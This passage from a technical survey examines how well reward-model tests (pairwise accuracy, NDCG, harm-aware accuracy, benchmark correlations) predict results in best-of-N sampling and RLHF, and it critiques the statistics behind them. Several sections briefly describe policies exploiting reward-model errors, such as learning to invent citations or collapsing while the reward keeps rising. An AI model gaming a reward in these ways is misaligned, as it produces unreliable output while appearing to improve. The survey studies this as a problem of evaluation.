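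One of the methods asks each user for a random number of votes and gives more weight to the longer runs, which are rarer. In simulations with five models, it averaged between 1 and 2.24 votes per user, although a few users had to vote many more times. An early release of votes from Chatbot Arena, a site where visitors compare language models, had fewer than three votes per user, and those votes were not repeats of the same comparison.

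The mathematics still applies if responses to one prompt replace models and the people judging them replace users and tasks, but the practical conditions are harder to meet. Aiyer and Shao assume that repeated votes are independent and that the link between benefit and choice is known and the same for everyone. A person who sees the same two responses again will probably remember their first verdict, so their votes would not be independent. Testing a reward model also requires an ordering for every prompt, so the large number of people that their method spreads over all tasks would have to judge each prompt.

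Asking people how much better one response is would supply some of the missing information in a single judgement, if they use the scale in similar ways. The tester also has to decide what the reference ordering should represent. If it should represent the majority's preference, one vote per person is enough, and B is rightly ranked first in the example. Repeated judgements matter only if the ordering should reflect average benefit. Counting wins doesn't avoid this choice. In Shah and Wainwright's simulations, counting wins worked even with two groups of opposite tastes, but it recovered the order of average win rates.

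## What pairwise accuracy hides about an ordering

Perfect labels and unlimited comparisons would give a reward model's exact pairwise accuracy, but that figure doesn't show which pairs the model gets wrong. Two reward models with the same accuracy can select very different responses for the user.

Suppose ten responses have a reference ordering from A, the best, to J, the worst. Reward model 1 ranks J first and leaves the rest in order: J, A, B, C, D, E, F, G, H, I. Reward model 2 ranks A first but misorders some of the others: A, E, D, C, B, H, G, F, I, J. Each model gets 9 of the 45 pairs wrong. If these are the ten responses in best-of-10 sampling, the user gets the worst response with model 1 and the best with model 2.

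| Measure | Reward model 1 | Reward model 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Pairwise accuracy | 80% | 80% |
| Kendall's tau | 0.6 | 0.6 |
| Averaged score, A against the other nine | 89% | 100% |
| Strict score, A against the other nine | 0 | 1 |
| Reciprocal rank of A | 0.5 | 1 |
| NDCG | 0.79 | 0.97 |
| Quality of the top-scored response (A = 9, J = 0) | 0 | 9 |

Normalised discounted cumulative gain (NDCG) comes from research on search engines. It divides the quality of the response in place $i$ by $\log_2(i+1)$, adds up the results and divides the total by the total for the perfect order. First place therefore gets full weight, second place 63% and tenth place 29%.

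The strict score and the reciprocal rank depend only on where A ends up. They would be the same if B were on top instead of J, although few users would notice that mistake. NDCG separates the two cases, at 0.99 with B on top and 0.79 with J on top, and the quality of the top-scored response separates them even more clearly. But both measures need a numerical quality for each response, which human comparisons don't provide.

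Wen and colleagues tested several top-weighted measures on ten reward models, with five responses per prompt. For best-of-N sampling, the rank correlation with the quality of the optimised policies was 0.650 for mean reciprocal rank, 0.655 for NDCG and 0.656 for accuracy. For PPO, the correlations were 0.675, 0.658 and 0.671. These differences are no larger than the variation between draws of responses, so giving more weight to the top of the ranking brought no visible gain. The ten models differed only in their share of flipped training labels, so they probably made similar kinds of mistakes, in which case a top-weighted measure would add little to accuracy.

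### Errors among good responses and among bad ones

Reinforcement learning with a Kullback–Leibler penalty has a known ideal solution, which multiplies each response's original probability by $e^{r/\beta}$, where $r$ is its score and $\beta$ the strength of the penalty, and then rescales. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Chasing the Tail*, used this solution to compare errors in different parts of the ranking. They assume that true quality is spread evenly from 0 to 1, that a response's score depends only on its quality, and that the scores are spread evenly too. If $g(u)$ is the true quality of responses with score $u$, the average quality after training is

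$$\frac{\int_0^1 g(u)\,e^{u/\beta}\,du}{\beta\,(e^{1/\beta}-1)}$$

The exponential gives most of the weight to responses with scores near 1.

Suppose a reward model ranks the best 44.7% of responses in reverse order and gets everything else right. Two random responses both fall into that group 20% of the time, so the model's pairwise accuracy is 80%. A model that reverses the worst 44.7% instead is also 80% accurate. With the penalty set at $\beta=0.1$, a perfect reward model raises average quality from 0.50 to 0.90. The model with the reversed bottom does practically as well, but the one with the reversed top reaches only 0.65. Quality under the reversed top peaks at 0.67 with a stronger penalty, and falls towards 0.55 as the developer weakens the penalty below $\beta=0.1$.

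Zhang and colleagues found that ordering the best 10% of responses correctly brings the policy close to the ideal once training has moved it a moderate distance, even if the rest are in the wrong order. This holds only if none of the rest score above that 10%. In the ten-response example, J's place relative to H and I hardly matters as long as J scores below A.

Their experiments offer some support. They trained policies on written grading criteria, which a language model had refined by comparing two responses to each prompt. Refining the criteria on responses from a stronger model raised win rates by 3 to 4 points on three of four prompt sets, and by 0.3 points on the fourth. Most sets had about 1,000 test prompts, so each win rate has a margin of error of about 3 points.

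Accuracy would be much more informative if errors were alike across the whole ranking. Wen and colleagues consider a score that equals true quality plus independent noise, both normally distributed with variances $\sigma_r^2$ and $\sigma^2$. An extra point of score then brings, on average, $\sigma_r^2/(\sigma_r^2+\sigma^2)$ points of true quality. They related this fraction to accuracy numerically, but it also has a simple closed form:

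$$\frac{\sigma_r^2}{\sigma_r^2+\sigma^2}=\cos^2(\pi a)$$

When pairwise accuracy is 70%, about 35% of the gain in score is real, rising to 65% at 80% accuracy and 90% at 90% accuracy. True quality never falls in this model, however hard the developer optimises, but it sometimes fell in the actual best-of-N experiments. It hardly declined when one reward model was the reference, but with another as the reference it declined under nearly every reward model tested, including some of similar accuracy.

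### Rare errors

Suppose one response in 1,000 is very bad but gets the highest score of all. A random pair contains such a response about 0.2% of the time, so these errors lower pairwise accuracy by at most about 0.2 points. At 80% accuracy, a tester would need about 154,000 independent pairs to get a margin of error that small. Best-of-N sampling, however, returns the bad response whenever one turns up among the N, which happens with probability

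$$1-(1-0.001)^N$$

| N | Chance of returning a bad response |
|---|---|
| 16 | 1.6% |
| 64 | 6.2% |
| 256 | 23% |
| 1,024 | 64% |
| 4,096 | 98% |

Gui, Shao and colleagues (2026) proved a general bound in *Whether or Where?*. If two reward models differ only on the top fraction $\delta$ of responses, their best-of-N results differ by at most $1-(1-\delta)^N$ times the range of quality. The difference is negligible until N approaches $1/\delta$.

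If 1 in 1,000 responses is bad, a tester has to sample about 3,000 to have a 95% chance of seeing one, because the chance of seeing none is $0.999^{3000}$, or about 5%. If none of $n$ sampled responses is bad, the tester can be 95% confident that the rate is below about $3/n$. Keeping the risk in best-of-1,024 below 5% requires a rate below 1 in 20,000. To establish that with the same confidence, the tester needs about 60,000 responses with no bad ones.

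The dangerous responses have the highest scores, so the tester can score all 60,000 responses and have judges label only the top few for each prompt. If the tester picks pairs at random instead, most labels go to responses that best-of-N sampling would never return.

Gui and colleagues build on this idea. Let $Q(u)$ be the average true quality of responses at score quantile $u$, where 0 is the lowest score for a prompt and 1 the highest. The average quality of the response that best-of-N returns is

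$$V(N)=\int_0^1 Q(u)\,N u^{N-1}\,du$$

With N = 64, 47% of the weight lies above the 99th percentile. If responses are either right or wrong and a share $\mu$ is right, then $V(2)=\mu^2+2\mu(1-\mu)a$, where $a$ is the pairwise accuracy between right and wrong responses. So for a single prompt, $a$ determines the result of best-of-2 exactly. As N grows, the result depends more on the top end of $Q$.

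They also proved that best-of-N can get worse with more samples only if $Q$ decreases somewhere. This depends on how large the rarest errors are. Suppose true quality has an upper limit and the score adds independent noise. With normally distributed noise, the quality of the chosen response keeps improving towards the best possible. With Laplace noise, which has more frequent extremes, it levels off. With heavy-tailed noise, such as Student's t, it eventually falls back to that of a random response, because an extreme score is then more likely to come from an extreme error than from high quality. If the noise is largest for the worst responses, even normal noise can make best-of-N worse than picking at random. In one simulation of this kind, best-of-N quality declined even though the reward model had a rank accuracy of 0.828.

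On real responses, such failures seem less common. Gui and colleagues tested learned reward models on public sets of 32 responses per prompt, covering mathematics, science, general knowledge, code and instruction following. Declines were rare, and all of them occurred in code. They also measured the average quality of each prompt's four top-scored responses relative to the prompt's overall average. This measure and ordinary rank accuracy predicted about equally well where limiting N would help. These results are reassuring for small N, but 32 responses per prompt can't show a decline that starts at 1,000.

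### Gaps between scores

Any transformation that preserves the order of the scores also preserves pairwise accuracy and the response that best-of-N returns. It can still change the result of reinforcement learning, because the policy learns from the sizes of the score differences. If a policy writes two responses equally often and their scores are 0.9 and 0.1, the higher-scoring one gains probability quickly. If the scores are 0.51 and 0.49, the order is the same, but the higher-scoring response gains probability much more slowly.

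Razin and colleagues capture this with reward variance, the variance of the scores among responses that the policy itself produces. It equals half the average squared difference between the scores of two such responses. In the example it is 0.16 for the first pair of scores and 0.0001 for the second. They proved that the training time needed to raise average quality by a fixed amount is at least proportional to

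$$(\text{average reward variance})^{-1/3}$$

A variance 1,600 times smaller raises this minimum by a factor of about 12. Policy-gradient methods, the standard algorithms for this kind of training, change a response's probability in proportion to how far its score is from the average. When the scores are nearly equal, the gradient almost vanishes, and the proof shows that it can't recover quickly.

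To test this, they trained a 2.8-billion-parameter Pythia model as the policy and treated ArmoRM's scores as true quality. They trained five reward models on different mixtures of the policy's own responses and responses from UltraFeedback, a public preference dataset. A sixth reward model was ArmoRM with the gaps between its scores reduced and the order unchanged.

| Reward model | Reward variance | Accuracy, policy's own responses | Accuracy, UltraFeedback responses |
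|---|---|---|---|
| Trained on the policy's responses only | 0.630 | 66.0% | 63.0% |
| Trained on half of each | 0.555 | 64.0% | 75.8% |
| Trained on UltraFeedback only | 0.314 | 58.7% | 76.2% |
| ArmoRM, squeezed | 0.111 | 100% | 100% |
| ArmoRM, unchanged | 0.256 | 100% | 100% |

The squeezed model improved the policy significantly more slowly than less accurate ones did. For the first couple of passes through the data, one of the learned reward models improved the policy more than the unchanged ArmoRM did, even though ArmoRM was the standard used to judge the policy. After one pass, the gain in true quality correlated at 0.83 with reward variance and at −0.28 with accuracy on the policy's own responses. The average of variance and accuracy had the highest correlation, 0.94. These correlations come from only six reward models, one of them built to have perfect accuracy and low variance,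 so the negative correlation is weak evidence about reward models in general.

The result is also more about the speed of training than its end point. With longer training, true quality under the learned reward models levelled off sooner and could decline. At a given level of true quality, policies trained with the more accurate reward models had typically moved less far from their starting point.

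Multiplying all scores by 10 raises the variance a hundredfold, but that alone doesn't improve the reward model. Razin and colleagues put all the models on a common scale before comparing them. The problem arises when a reward model uses most of its range on differences that never occur among the policy's responses. For example, it may score sensible answers far above gibberish but give the sensible ones nearly equal scores. Reward variance therefore depends on the policy as well as the reward model. Measuring it takes little effort, because the tester only has to sample and score some responses per prompt and needs no labels.

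### What a low average error guarantees

*The Perils of Optimizing Learned Reward Functions* (Lukas Fluri, Leon Lang and colleagues, 2025) studies reward models whose average error is low on the test data but whose use leads to high regret. Regret is how far the optimised policy falls short of the best possible one. The paper proves that, for a given data distribution that covers every possibility, a low enough average error guarantees low regret. It also proves that for any fixed level of average error, however small, there are data distributions on which a reward model with that error leads to high regret.

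The results are consistent because how low the average error must be depends on the probability of the rarest response. If that response makes up a share $p$ of the data, an average error of $\varepsilon$ allows an error of up to $\varepsilon/p$ on it. A text of 100 tokens, each with a probability of one half, has a probability of about $10^{-30}$. No test could establish an average error small enough to rule out a large error on that text. Fluri and colleagues showed that similar problems remain when a penalty keeps the policy close to its starting point.

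The rare response can be an ordinary one. *Optimal Use of Preferences in Artificial Intelligence Algorithms* (2026) splits the score into true acceptability and a spurious part. For instance, answers with citations may usually be better in the training data, but a policy that learns to invent citations breaks the link between citations and quality. The paper gives an example in which training the policy lowers the share of acceptable responses even though the reward model looked predictive on its own training data.

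These arguments cover optimisation of any strength. For best-of-N sampling, where N limits the strength, Sriraman and Block (2026), in *Revisiting the (Sub)Optimality of Best-of-N for Inference-Time Alignment*, derived a guarantee directly from pairwise accuracy. They fix one prompt and assume that all N responses are independent draws from the policy. Let $\varepsilon$ be the pairwise error, which without ties is $1-a$, measured on pairs from that same policy. The outcome is the win rate, the probability that the selected response is truly better than an ordinary response from the policy, with ties counting half. Compared with any other policy $\pi^*$, best-of-N falls short by at most a constant times

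$$N\varepsilon\ln\frac1\varepsilon+\mathcal{E}_M(\pi^*\Vert\pi),\qquad M=\frac{N}{\ln(1/\varepsilon)}$$

The second term measures how often $\pi^*$ produces responses that are more than M times as likely under $\pi^*$ as under the original policy $\pi$. It shrinks as N grows, because more draws are more likely to include those responses. The first term grows with N, because best-of-N can make a response up to N times as likely as a single draw does, and so can multiply the effect of the reward model's errors by up to N.

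Sriraman and Block also proved that, in the worst case, best-of-N with a well-chosen N is within a logarithmic factor of the optimal way to select from the same samples and scores.

At ordinary accuracies, the bound guarantees very little. Ignoring the unknown constant, its first term exceeds 1 once N reaches 4 at 80% accuracy, or 22 at 99%. A win rate can't fall short by more than 1, so from then on the bound rules nothing out. Best-of-N often works with far more samples because the errors of real reward models aren't arranged in the most damaging way, but pairwise accuracy alone doesn't measure how they are arranged.

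The paper also proposes a variant that picks a response at random from the top $1/M$ of the samples. Its guarantee contains $M\varepsilon$ instead of $N\varepsilon$, so the guarantee does not get worse as N grows. In the rare-error example, a developer who drew 1,024 responses and returned one of the top 16 at random would give the user a bad response about 6% of the time instead of 64%. Plain best-of-64 has the same risk and needs fewer samples, so the variant mainly protects developers who might otherwise raise N too far.

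All of this concerns win rates, which count a slightly worse response and a dangerous one as one loss each. Average quality is more relevant for a developer worried about rare disasters. Sriraman and Block show that a small pairwise error does not guarantee good average quality. An earlier analysis, which Block co-wrote in 2025, measured error as the squared difference in scores and found that best-of-N was not optimal for average quality.

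### Errors that speed up training

Accuracy treats every wrongly ordered pair as equally bad. Shang, Strauss and colleagues (2026), in *When Errors Can Be Beneficial*, published in April, asked which errors actually slow down a policy's improvement in reinforcement learning. They analyse a simplified policy that answers a single prompt and trains on exact gradients. In the simplest case, each response $y$ has its own adjustable weight, called a logit, which changes at the rate

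$$\pi(y)\,\big(r(y)-\bar r\big)$$

where $\pi(y)$ is the response's current probability, $r(y)$ its score and $\bar r$ the policy's average score. A response therefore gains ground only if it scores above average, and it gains faster if the policy already produces it often. This leads to five kinds of error:

| Kind | Error | Effect |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful | A bad response scores higher than the best one | The policy can end up producing the bad response |
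| Harmful | A bad but likely response gets a middling score | The policy can stall on it |
| Benign | A response has a wrong score below the policy's average | It generally gains no probability, so the size of the error hardly matters, unless it is the best response |
| Benign | A response that the policy almost never writes has a wrong score | It barely affects the updates |
| Beneficial | A mediocre but likely response gets a low score | The policy can move straight to the best response |

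One of their simulations shows how a scoring error can speed up training. The best response has a true quality of 1 and an initial probability of 5%. A mediocre response has a quality of 0.8 and a probability of 50%, and three bad responses, each with a quality of −1, share the remaining 45%. With correct scores, the average score is 0, so the logit of the mediocre response grows at 0.5 × 0.8 = 0.40 and that of the best response at only 0.05 × 1 = 0.05. The best response loses probability at first, and the policy settles on the mediocre one for a long time. If the mediocre response is wrongly scored −1, the average drops to −0.9. The logit of the best response then grows at 0.05 × 1.9 = 0.095, while all the other logits shrink. The altered scores order fewer pairs correctly, because they no longer separate the mediocre response from the bad ones, but they train the policy faster.

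Shang and colleagues proved that the time saved can be arbitrarily long if the best response is rare enough at the start, but the proven ratio between the two times grows slowly. If the best response starts with probability $p$, the time is at least of order $p^{-14/13}$ with correct scores and at most of order $p^{-1}$ with the helpful error. Ignoring constants, the ratio is about 3 when $p$ is one in a million. The advantage also depends on how the policy represents the responses. If it represents the mediocre response and the best one similarly, learning the mediocre one doesn't necessarily hinder learning the best one.

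Errors on unlikely responses are also not always harmless. The proof that they are harmless covers a limited training time and applies only to responses whose probability is below a threshold, which shrinks exponentially as that time grows. The proof's protection doesn't extend to best-of-N sampling with a large N, which selects the highest-scoring response from many samples and so can pick out rare ones.

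The researchers saw a similar effect in real training when they asked a small Qwen model to satisfy two constraints at once, an easy one (start with a verb) and a hard one (begin each word with the next letter of the alphabet). The model learned only the easy one when each constraint earned half a point. When it earned a point only for satisfying both, it learned both in about half the runs and neither in the rest.

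### Harm-aware accuracy

From this theory Shang and colleagues derived a modified accuracy that ignores errors unlikely to do harm. A rejected response that outscores the chosen one counts as an error only if its score also reaches the policy's average score for that prompt, $\bar r(x)$, which they estimate from ten sampled responses. For $n$ items, each with a chosen response $y_i^+$ and rejected responses $y_{ik}^-$, harm-aware accuracy is

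$$\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^{n}\mathbf 1\Big\{\max_k r(x_i,y_{ik}^-)<\max\big(r(x_i,y_i^+),\,\bar r(x_i)\big)\Big\}$$

A weighted version gives more weight to items whose responses the policy is likely to write.

They trained four small language models with each of 13 reward models on UltraFeedback prompts, three times per combination, and again used ArmoRM as the standard of true quality. They measured accuracy on 500 of those prompts, each with one chosen and one rejected response. The table gives the rank correlation between accuracy and the gain in true quality. It also gives the regret, which here means the share of the largest possible gain that a developer loses by choosing the most accurate reward model. All the figures can be calculated from the published scores.

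| Language model | Correlation, standard | Correlation, harm-aware | Regret, standard | Regret, harm-aware |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct | 0.14 | 0.29 | 26% | 0% |
| Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct | −0.11 | 0.39 | 18% | 0% |
| OLMo-2-1B-SFT | −0.21 | −0.18 | 16% | 22% |
| Qwen3-1.7B-Base | 0.34 | 0.34 | 3% | 3% |

The harm-aware version helped with both Llama models and made little or no difference to the correlations for the other two. Weighting by probability didn't help consistently. With 13 reward models, a rank correlation has a standard error of nearly 0.3, so even the largest improvement is uncertain. The regret figures are even less certain. For the larger Llama model, the harm-aware choice and the standard choice differ by two prompts out of 500 in harm-aware accuracy. For OLMo they differ by one, and the harm-aware choice was worse.

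Neither measure predicted the effects of the reward model InternLM2-1.8B. It ordered 82.8% of the pairs correctly, which put it in the middle of the field, and its harm-aware accuracy for the smaller Llama model was also unremarkable, at 85.0%. Yet it produced the largest gain of all 13 reward models for OLMo and made the smaller Llama model much worse. A GPT judge preferred the resulting Llama model to its original version in only 0.9% of comparisons. RM-Gemma-2B, the least accurate of the 13, produced the second-largest gain for both OLMo and the larger Llama model.

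The correction also depends on how the policy's responses compare with those in the test. The Qwen model had no instruction training, and its responses' average score was so low that the new rule changed the accuracy of only three reward models, by at most two prompts each. If a strong policy were instead tested on old, weak responses, nearly every rejected response would score below the policy's average, and almost any reward model would look close to perfect.

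Shang and colleagues suspect that rankings contain too little information about true quality for any reweighting to close the gap. The choice of prompts also matters. When they computed the same measures on RewardBench 2 instead of the training prompts, the correlations were negative and the regret was high.

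## How well test scores predict results in use

Developers rarely try out every candidate reward model, so they pick one by its test score and hope that the score predicts how well it will work in use. To check this, researchers score several reward models on a test, use each one for best-of-N sampling or reinforcement learning, and correlate the test scores with the quality of the resulting responses. The correlations are mostly positive for best-of-N sampling but range from strongly positive to strongly negative for reinforcement learning, where most were calculated from fewer than 20 reward models.

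### Best-of-N sampling

In 2024, Wen and colleagues used each of ten reward models in turn as the reference for judging the other nine. They found a Spearman rank correlation of 0.75 between a model's accuracy on the RewardBench pairs and the quality of its best-of-N results. Picking the most accurate of the nine was useful but unreliable. That model had a mean reciprocal rank of 0.63 in use, compared with 0.31 for a random pick.

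Zhou and colleagues checked RMB the same year with best-of-5 sampling from several small chat models. They used three outside measures: MixEval-Hard for questions with known answers, Arena-Hard for helpfulness and AdvBench for safety. RMB's pairwise and list scores both correlated positively with the results, and the list scores generally correlated more strongly. RewardBench scores correlated poorly. The check covered only conventional reward models, and RMB's leaderboard has just eight of those. The advantage of lists is plausible, since list tests and best-of-5 sampling both involve picking the best of several responses, but with so few models it could easily be chance.

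Malik and colleagues ran the largest study, which used 113 reward models, 16 responses per prompt and seven outside benchmarks. The Pearson correlation between the average RewardBench 2 score and the average result on those benchmarks was 0.87. Factuality was the most predictive of the six domains, and the mathematics domain predicted results in mathematics and code especially well.

Malik and colleagues deliberately took all the responses from one fairly weak policy, Tulu 3 8B SFT. They also tried three stronger models, but too many of their 16 responses were correct, so the reward model's choice mattered less, and even the results on different benchmarks stopped correlating with one another. The figure of 0.87 therefore applies when the choice of response matters a lot, and a developer with a strong policy and easy prompts should expect a lower figure.

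*Unsupervised Multimodal Reward Modeling* (October 2026) found cases where a reward model's test score did not predict how well it selected responses. A small reward model trained to prefer a policy's image captions to damaged copies of them scored 68.9% on Multimodal RewardBench, yet the captions it picked were no better than random picks in any of four tests. A second model, trained to prefer human captions to the policy's own, scored 36.0%, which is below chance, and picked captions with more invented objects than random picks had. It had apparently learned to distinguish human captions from machine ones, which doesn't help when a machine wrote every candidate. On hard questions about images, the reward model that selected answers best scored lowest of the recent models on the standard tests.

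### Reinforcement learning

The correlation Wen and colleagues measured was 0.75 with best-of-N sampling but 0.61 with PPO. The PPO correlation also kept falling as GPT-4o paraphrased more of the test prompts, while the best-of-N correlation changed less.

*How to Evaluate Reward Models for RLHF* (Frick, Li and colleagues, 2024) measured results in use through votes from real users. Nine reward models each scored 16 responses to each of 8,000 prompts. The researchers paired each reward model's highest-scoring responses with lower-ranked ones and used the pairs to train a separate copy of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. They trained with direct preference optimisation (DPO), which adjusts a model on a fixed set of chosen and rejected responses. They then put the nine trained copies on Chatbot Arena for six days in September 2024, alongside three models without this training for comparison, and collected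 12,190 votes.

Frick and colleagues' test set, Preference Proxy Evaluations, combines 16,038 earlier votes from Chatbot Arena with correct and incorrect answers to benchmark questions. Of the many statistics they tried on both parts, plain pairwise accuracy on the earlier votes predicted the new votes best, with a Pearson correlation of 0.77. They also measured how well a reward model's choices reproduce the ranking of 20 language models, but this had almost no correlation with the new votes. They suggest that such a ranking averages away the errors on individual pairs. RewardBench scores correlated negatively with the new votes.

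The gains were small. The best policy beat the starting model by 38 points on the Arena scale, which means users would prefer it about 55% of the time. Four of the nine policies scored slightly below the starting model, but the differences were within the margin of error.

Malik and colleagues ran PPO with 17 reward models and averaged the results over nine tasks. They published every score, so the correlations for different subsets can be calculated:

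| Reward models included | RewardBench 2 and best-of-N | RewardBench 2 and PPO |
|---|---|---|
| All 17 | 0.91 | 0.72 |
| Without the single worst one | 0.87 | 0.21 |
| Without the three trained on flipped labels | 0.65 | −0.72 |
| Only the nine good ones that match the policy | 0.71 | −0.26 |

One reward model, with a RewardBench 2 score of only 6.1, produces most of the positive correlation between test scores and PPO results. The negative correlation comes from the models with the highest test scores. These three, built on Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, scored up to 72.6 but raised the Tulu policy only from 54.1 to between 54.5 and 56.4. Two more had a Tulu base but were trained only on prompts unlike those in the PPO training, and they raised the policy to 57.0 and 58.5. The nine that matched the policy in both base model and prompts raised it to between 59.5 and 60.7, although their test scores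 ranged from 49.8 to 68.5.

In this experiment, a very low score was a warning sign, but scores above roughly 50 did not predict PPO results. Malik and colleagues advise developers to copy the training recipe of a high-scoring reward model and apply it to their own starting model, instead of downloading the finished one. The advice is sensible, and the gap persisted when they repeated the runs with a weaker penalty. But the evidence on lineage comes from three reward models that share one base model, so something else about that base could be responsible.

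In *R-Align*, Lai, Huang and colleagues (2026) trained a Qwen3-8B policy with each of two language models that write out a reason before choosing between responses.

| | Qwen3-14B | RRM-32B |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy on HelpSteer3 | 74.1% | 74.7% |
| Accuracy on RewardBench 2 | 87.9% | 88.5% |
| Accuracy on Frick and colleagues' human votes | 65.2% | 65.1% |
| Right choice on HelpSteer3 for an unsound reason | 40.0% of right choices | 59.0% of right choices |
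| Policy after training | kept improving | collapsed |

The reward rose steadily in both runs, so anyone watching only the reward would have missed the collapse. Lai and colleagues attribute the collapse to the judge's reasons for its choices. A judge that prefers the kinder answer because it has bullet points ranks the pair correctly, but it teaches the policy to write bullet points. Across their training runs, accuracy correlated with the outcome at only 0.22 to 0.38. For a score that also requires a sound reason, the correlation reached 0.947 on HelpSteer3. However, Gemini 3 Pro both wrote the reference reasons and decided which reasons matched them, so the score may partly measure how closely a judge's reasons resemble Gemini's. The method can't be used on conventional reward models because they don't give reasons.

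### Why the studies disagree

Findings conflict most clearly on whether accuracy on the human votes collected by Frick and colleagues predicts results in use. In their own experiment, this accuracy had a correlation of 0.77 with the outcome. Malik and colleagues ran the same test on their reward models and found a correlation of −0.29 with PPO results among the 14 models not trained on flipped labels.

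The studies used different outcomes. Frick and colleagues predicted votes on Chatbot Arena from earlier votes on Chatbot Arena, so both the test and the outcome reflect the tastes of the same kind of user, including a preference for certain styles. When they adjusted the outcome for style, the correlations for human votes fell slightly, while those for correct answers stayed the same. Malik and colleagues averaged results on benchmarks, where style counts for less. *PRMB* (2026), a test for counselling dialogues, judges best-of-16 results from four policies by BERTScore, a measure of similarity between texts. The paper acknowledges that this doesn't fully capture whether a reply is therapeutically appropriate. A reward model that ranks wise but unusual replies highly could therefore score badly.

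The optimisers also use the reward model differently. In Frick and colleagues' DPO experiment, the reward model ranked responses from the starting policy once and was not used again. With PPO, it has to score whatever the policy learns to write, including responses that exploit its errors. Frick and colleagues note this limit and warn against applying their result to other methods.

Wen and colleagues' reference was a reward model that differed from the tested models only in its flipped labels. This removes human error and any mismatch of lineage, but also the differences between independently built reward models, so the 0.75 and 0.61 may be of little use for choosing between different companies' products.

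A fourth cause is how widely the reward models' test scores vary. If test scores and results correlate at 0.8 in a broad group, they correlate at only 0.55 in a group with half the spread in test scores and the same scatter around the trend. Malik and colleagues included reward models they had deliberately spoiled, whereas Frick and colleagues chose theirs from the high scorers on RewardBench. This selection makes a weak correlation with RewardBench likely, so the negative correlation they found isn't good evidence that RewardBench scores are misleading in general.

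### The sample is the number of reward models

A correlation between test scores and results has one data point per reward model. More prompts or votes make each point more precise but don't add points. In Frick and colleagues' experiment, voting noise accounts for only about 8% of the variance among the nine policies, which would lower a perfect correlation to about 0.96. Doubling the votes would have made almost no difference. Each reward model also trained only one policy, so some of the scatter comes from chance variation in training, which more votes can't remove.

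The statistician Ronald Fisher found the usual way to put an interval around a correlation $r$. The transformed value

$$z=\frac12\ln\frac{1+r}{1-r}$$

has a standard error of about $1/\sqrt{n-3}$, where $n$ is here the number of reward models. Adding and subtracting 1.96 standard errors and transforming back gives the 95% interval.

| Study and use | Reward models | Correlation | Approximate 95% interval |
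|---|---|---|---|
| Wen and colleagues, best-of-N | 9 per reference | 0.75 | 0.18 to 0.94 |
| Wen and colleagues, PPO | 9 per reference | 0.61 | −0.09 to 0.91 |
| Frick and colleagues, DPO | 9 | 0.77 | 0.22 to 0.95 |
| Malik and colleagues, best-of-N | 113 | 0.87 | 0.82 to 0.91 |
| Malik and colleagues, PPO, no flipped labels | 14 | −0.72 | −0.91 to −0.31 |

The intervals treat the reward models as a random sample from some larger group, but none of the sets was sampled randomly. The intervals for Wen and colleagues are probably too wide, because the study averaged over ten references. But its 90 combinations reuse the same ten reward models, so they provide far less information than 90 independent data points would. The interval for the 113 reward models is probably too narrow, because many of the 120 that Malik and colleagues trained differ only in settings such as the learning rate, and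 near-copies add little information.

A single reward model can strongly affect a result even when nobody has deliberately degraded it. In Frick and colleagues' data, reward models' accuracy at distinguishing correct from incorrect answers, averaged over five benchmarks, has a correlation of 0.60 with the Arena scores of the nine policies. Excluding Athene-RM-70B, which ranked first on both measures, lowers the correlation to 0.33.

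Kim and colleagues' 2025 comparison of 16 test designs used 14 reward models, so by the same arithmetic, an observed r² of 0.85 has a 95% interval from about 0.59 to 0.95. The improvement from 0.92 to 0.94 when they used nine rejected solutions instead of three is well within sampling error.

### Six reward models and a thousand examples

Ma and colleagues compared Personalized RewardBench with two older tests of personal preference. They used six conventional reward models to guide a small policy, Qwen2.5-0.5B-Instruct, by best-of-16 sampling and by PPO. A larger Qwen model then judged whether the responses met each user's criteria. The Spearman correlation between the reward models' scores on Personalized RewardBench and these judged results was 0.26 for best-of-16 and 0.37 for PPO, compared with 0.03 to 0.14 for the older tests. They conclude that their test faithfully predicts how a reward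 model will steer a policy.

To support the ranking, the paper reports Wilson intervals of about 3 points either way, and it stresses that these cover the 767 to 1,074 examples in each domain rather than the six reward models. The intervals show how precisely the test measures each reward model's accuracy, but the claim that the test predicts results in use depends on six data points. The intervals for the correlation between test scores and results run from −0.70 to 0.88 for best-of-16 and from −0.63 to 0.91 for PPO. If test scores were unrelated to results, a correlation at least as high as the 0.26 for best-of-16 would still occur about a third of the time, and one at least as high as the 0.37 for PPO a quarter of the time. With six models, only a correlation of 0.886 or more is significant at the 5% level.

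Removing one reward model at a time shows how little holds the figures in place:

| Reward models included | Best-of-16 | PPO |
|---|---|---|
| All six | 0.26 | 0.37 |
| Without InternLM2-1.8B | 0.70 | 0.90 |
| Without InternLM2-7B | −0.30 | −0.10 |

InternLM2-1.8B was the least accurate of the six reward models on the test, at 54%, but second best in both uses. InternLM2-7B ranked first on the test and in both uses. The test can therefore appear to predict results in use very well or not at all, depending on which of these two models is in the sample.

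Ma and colleagues also report NDCG, which gives more weight to the top of a ranking. For best-of-16, their test scores 0.92, against 0.66 and 0.70 for the others. Under their version of the formula, a random order of six models averages 0.70, and an order with the right winner first and the other five shuffled averages 0.94. The 0.92 therefore shows only that the test put InternLM2-7B first, which a random order does one time in six.

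The PPO results are also erratic. Training with InternLM2-20B lowered the policy's score from 0.138 to 0.009 on questions about society and culture but raised it from 0.148 to 0.214 on lifestyle questions. Ma and colleagues ran PPO without a penalty for moving away from the starting policy, which makes such collapses more likely. Personalized RewardBench's accuracy figures are still as precise as Ma and colleagues say, and it may well predict results better than the older tests do, but six reward models are too few to show that.

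### The best of many designs

Researchers often try many test designs and highlight the one with the highest correlation. That correlation is too high on average, for the same reason that the top score on a leaderboard tends to be too high. Suppose ten designs all have a true correlation of 0.5 with the results, and their errors are independent. The last column shows the typical measured correlation for the best of the ten.

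| Reward models | 95% interval around an observed 0.8 | Best of ten designs with a true 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| 6 | −0.03 to 0.98 | 0.89 |
| 9 | 0.29 to 0.96 | 0.83 |
| 14 | 0.47 to 0.93 | 0.77 |
| 50 | 0.67 to 0.88 | 0.65 |
| 100 | 0.72 to 0.86 | 0.61 |

Real designs share their reward models and often their prompts, so their errors are correlated and the inflation is smaller. But researchers also try more than ten designs. For the human votes alone, Frick and colleagues correlated seven statistics in each of seven prompt categories with the outcome, giving 49 correlations from nine reward models. Their correlation of 0.77 is probably somewhat inflated, although accuracy was an obvious statistic to try before anyone saw the data.

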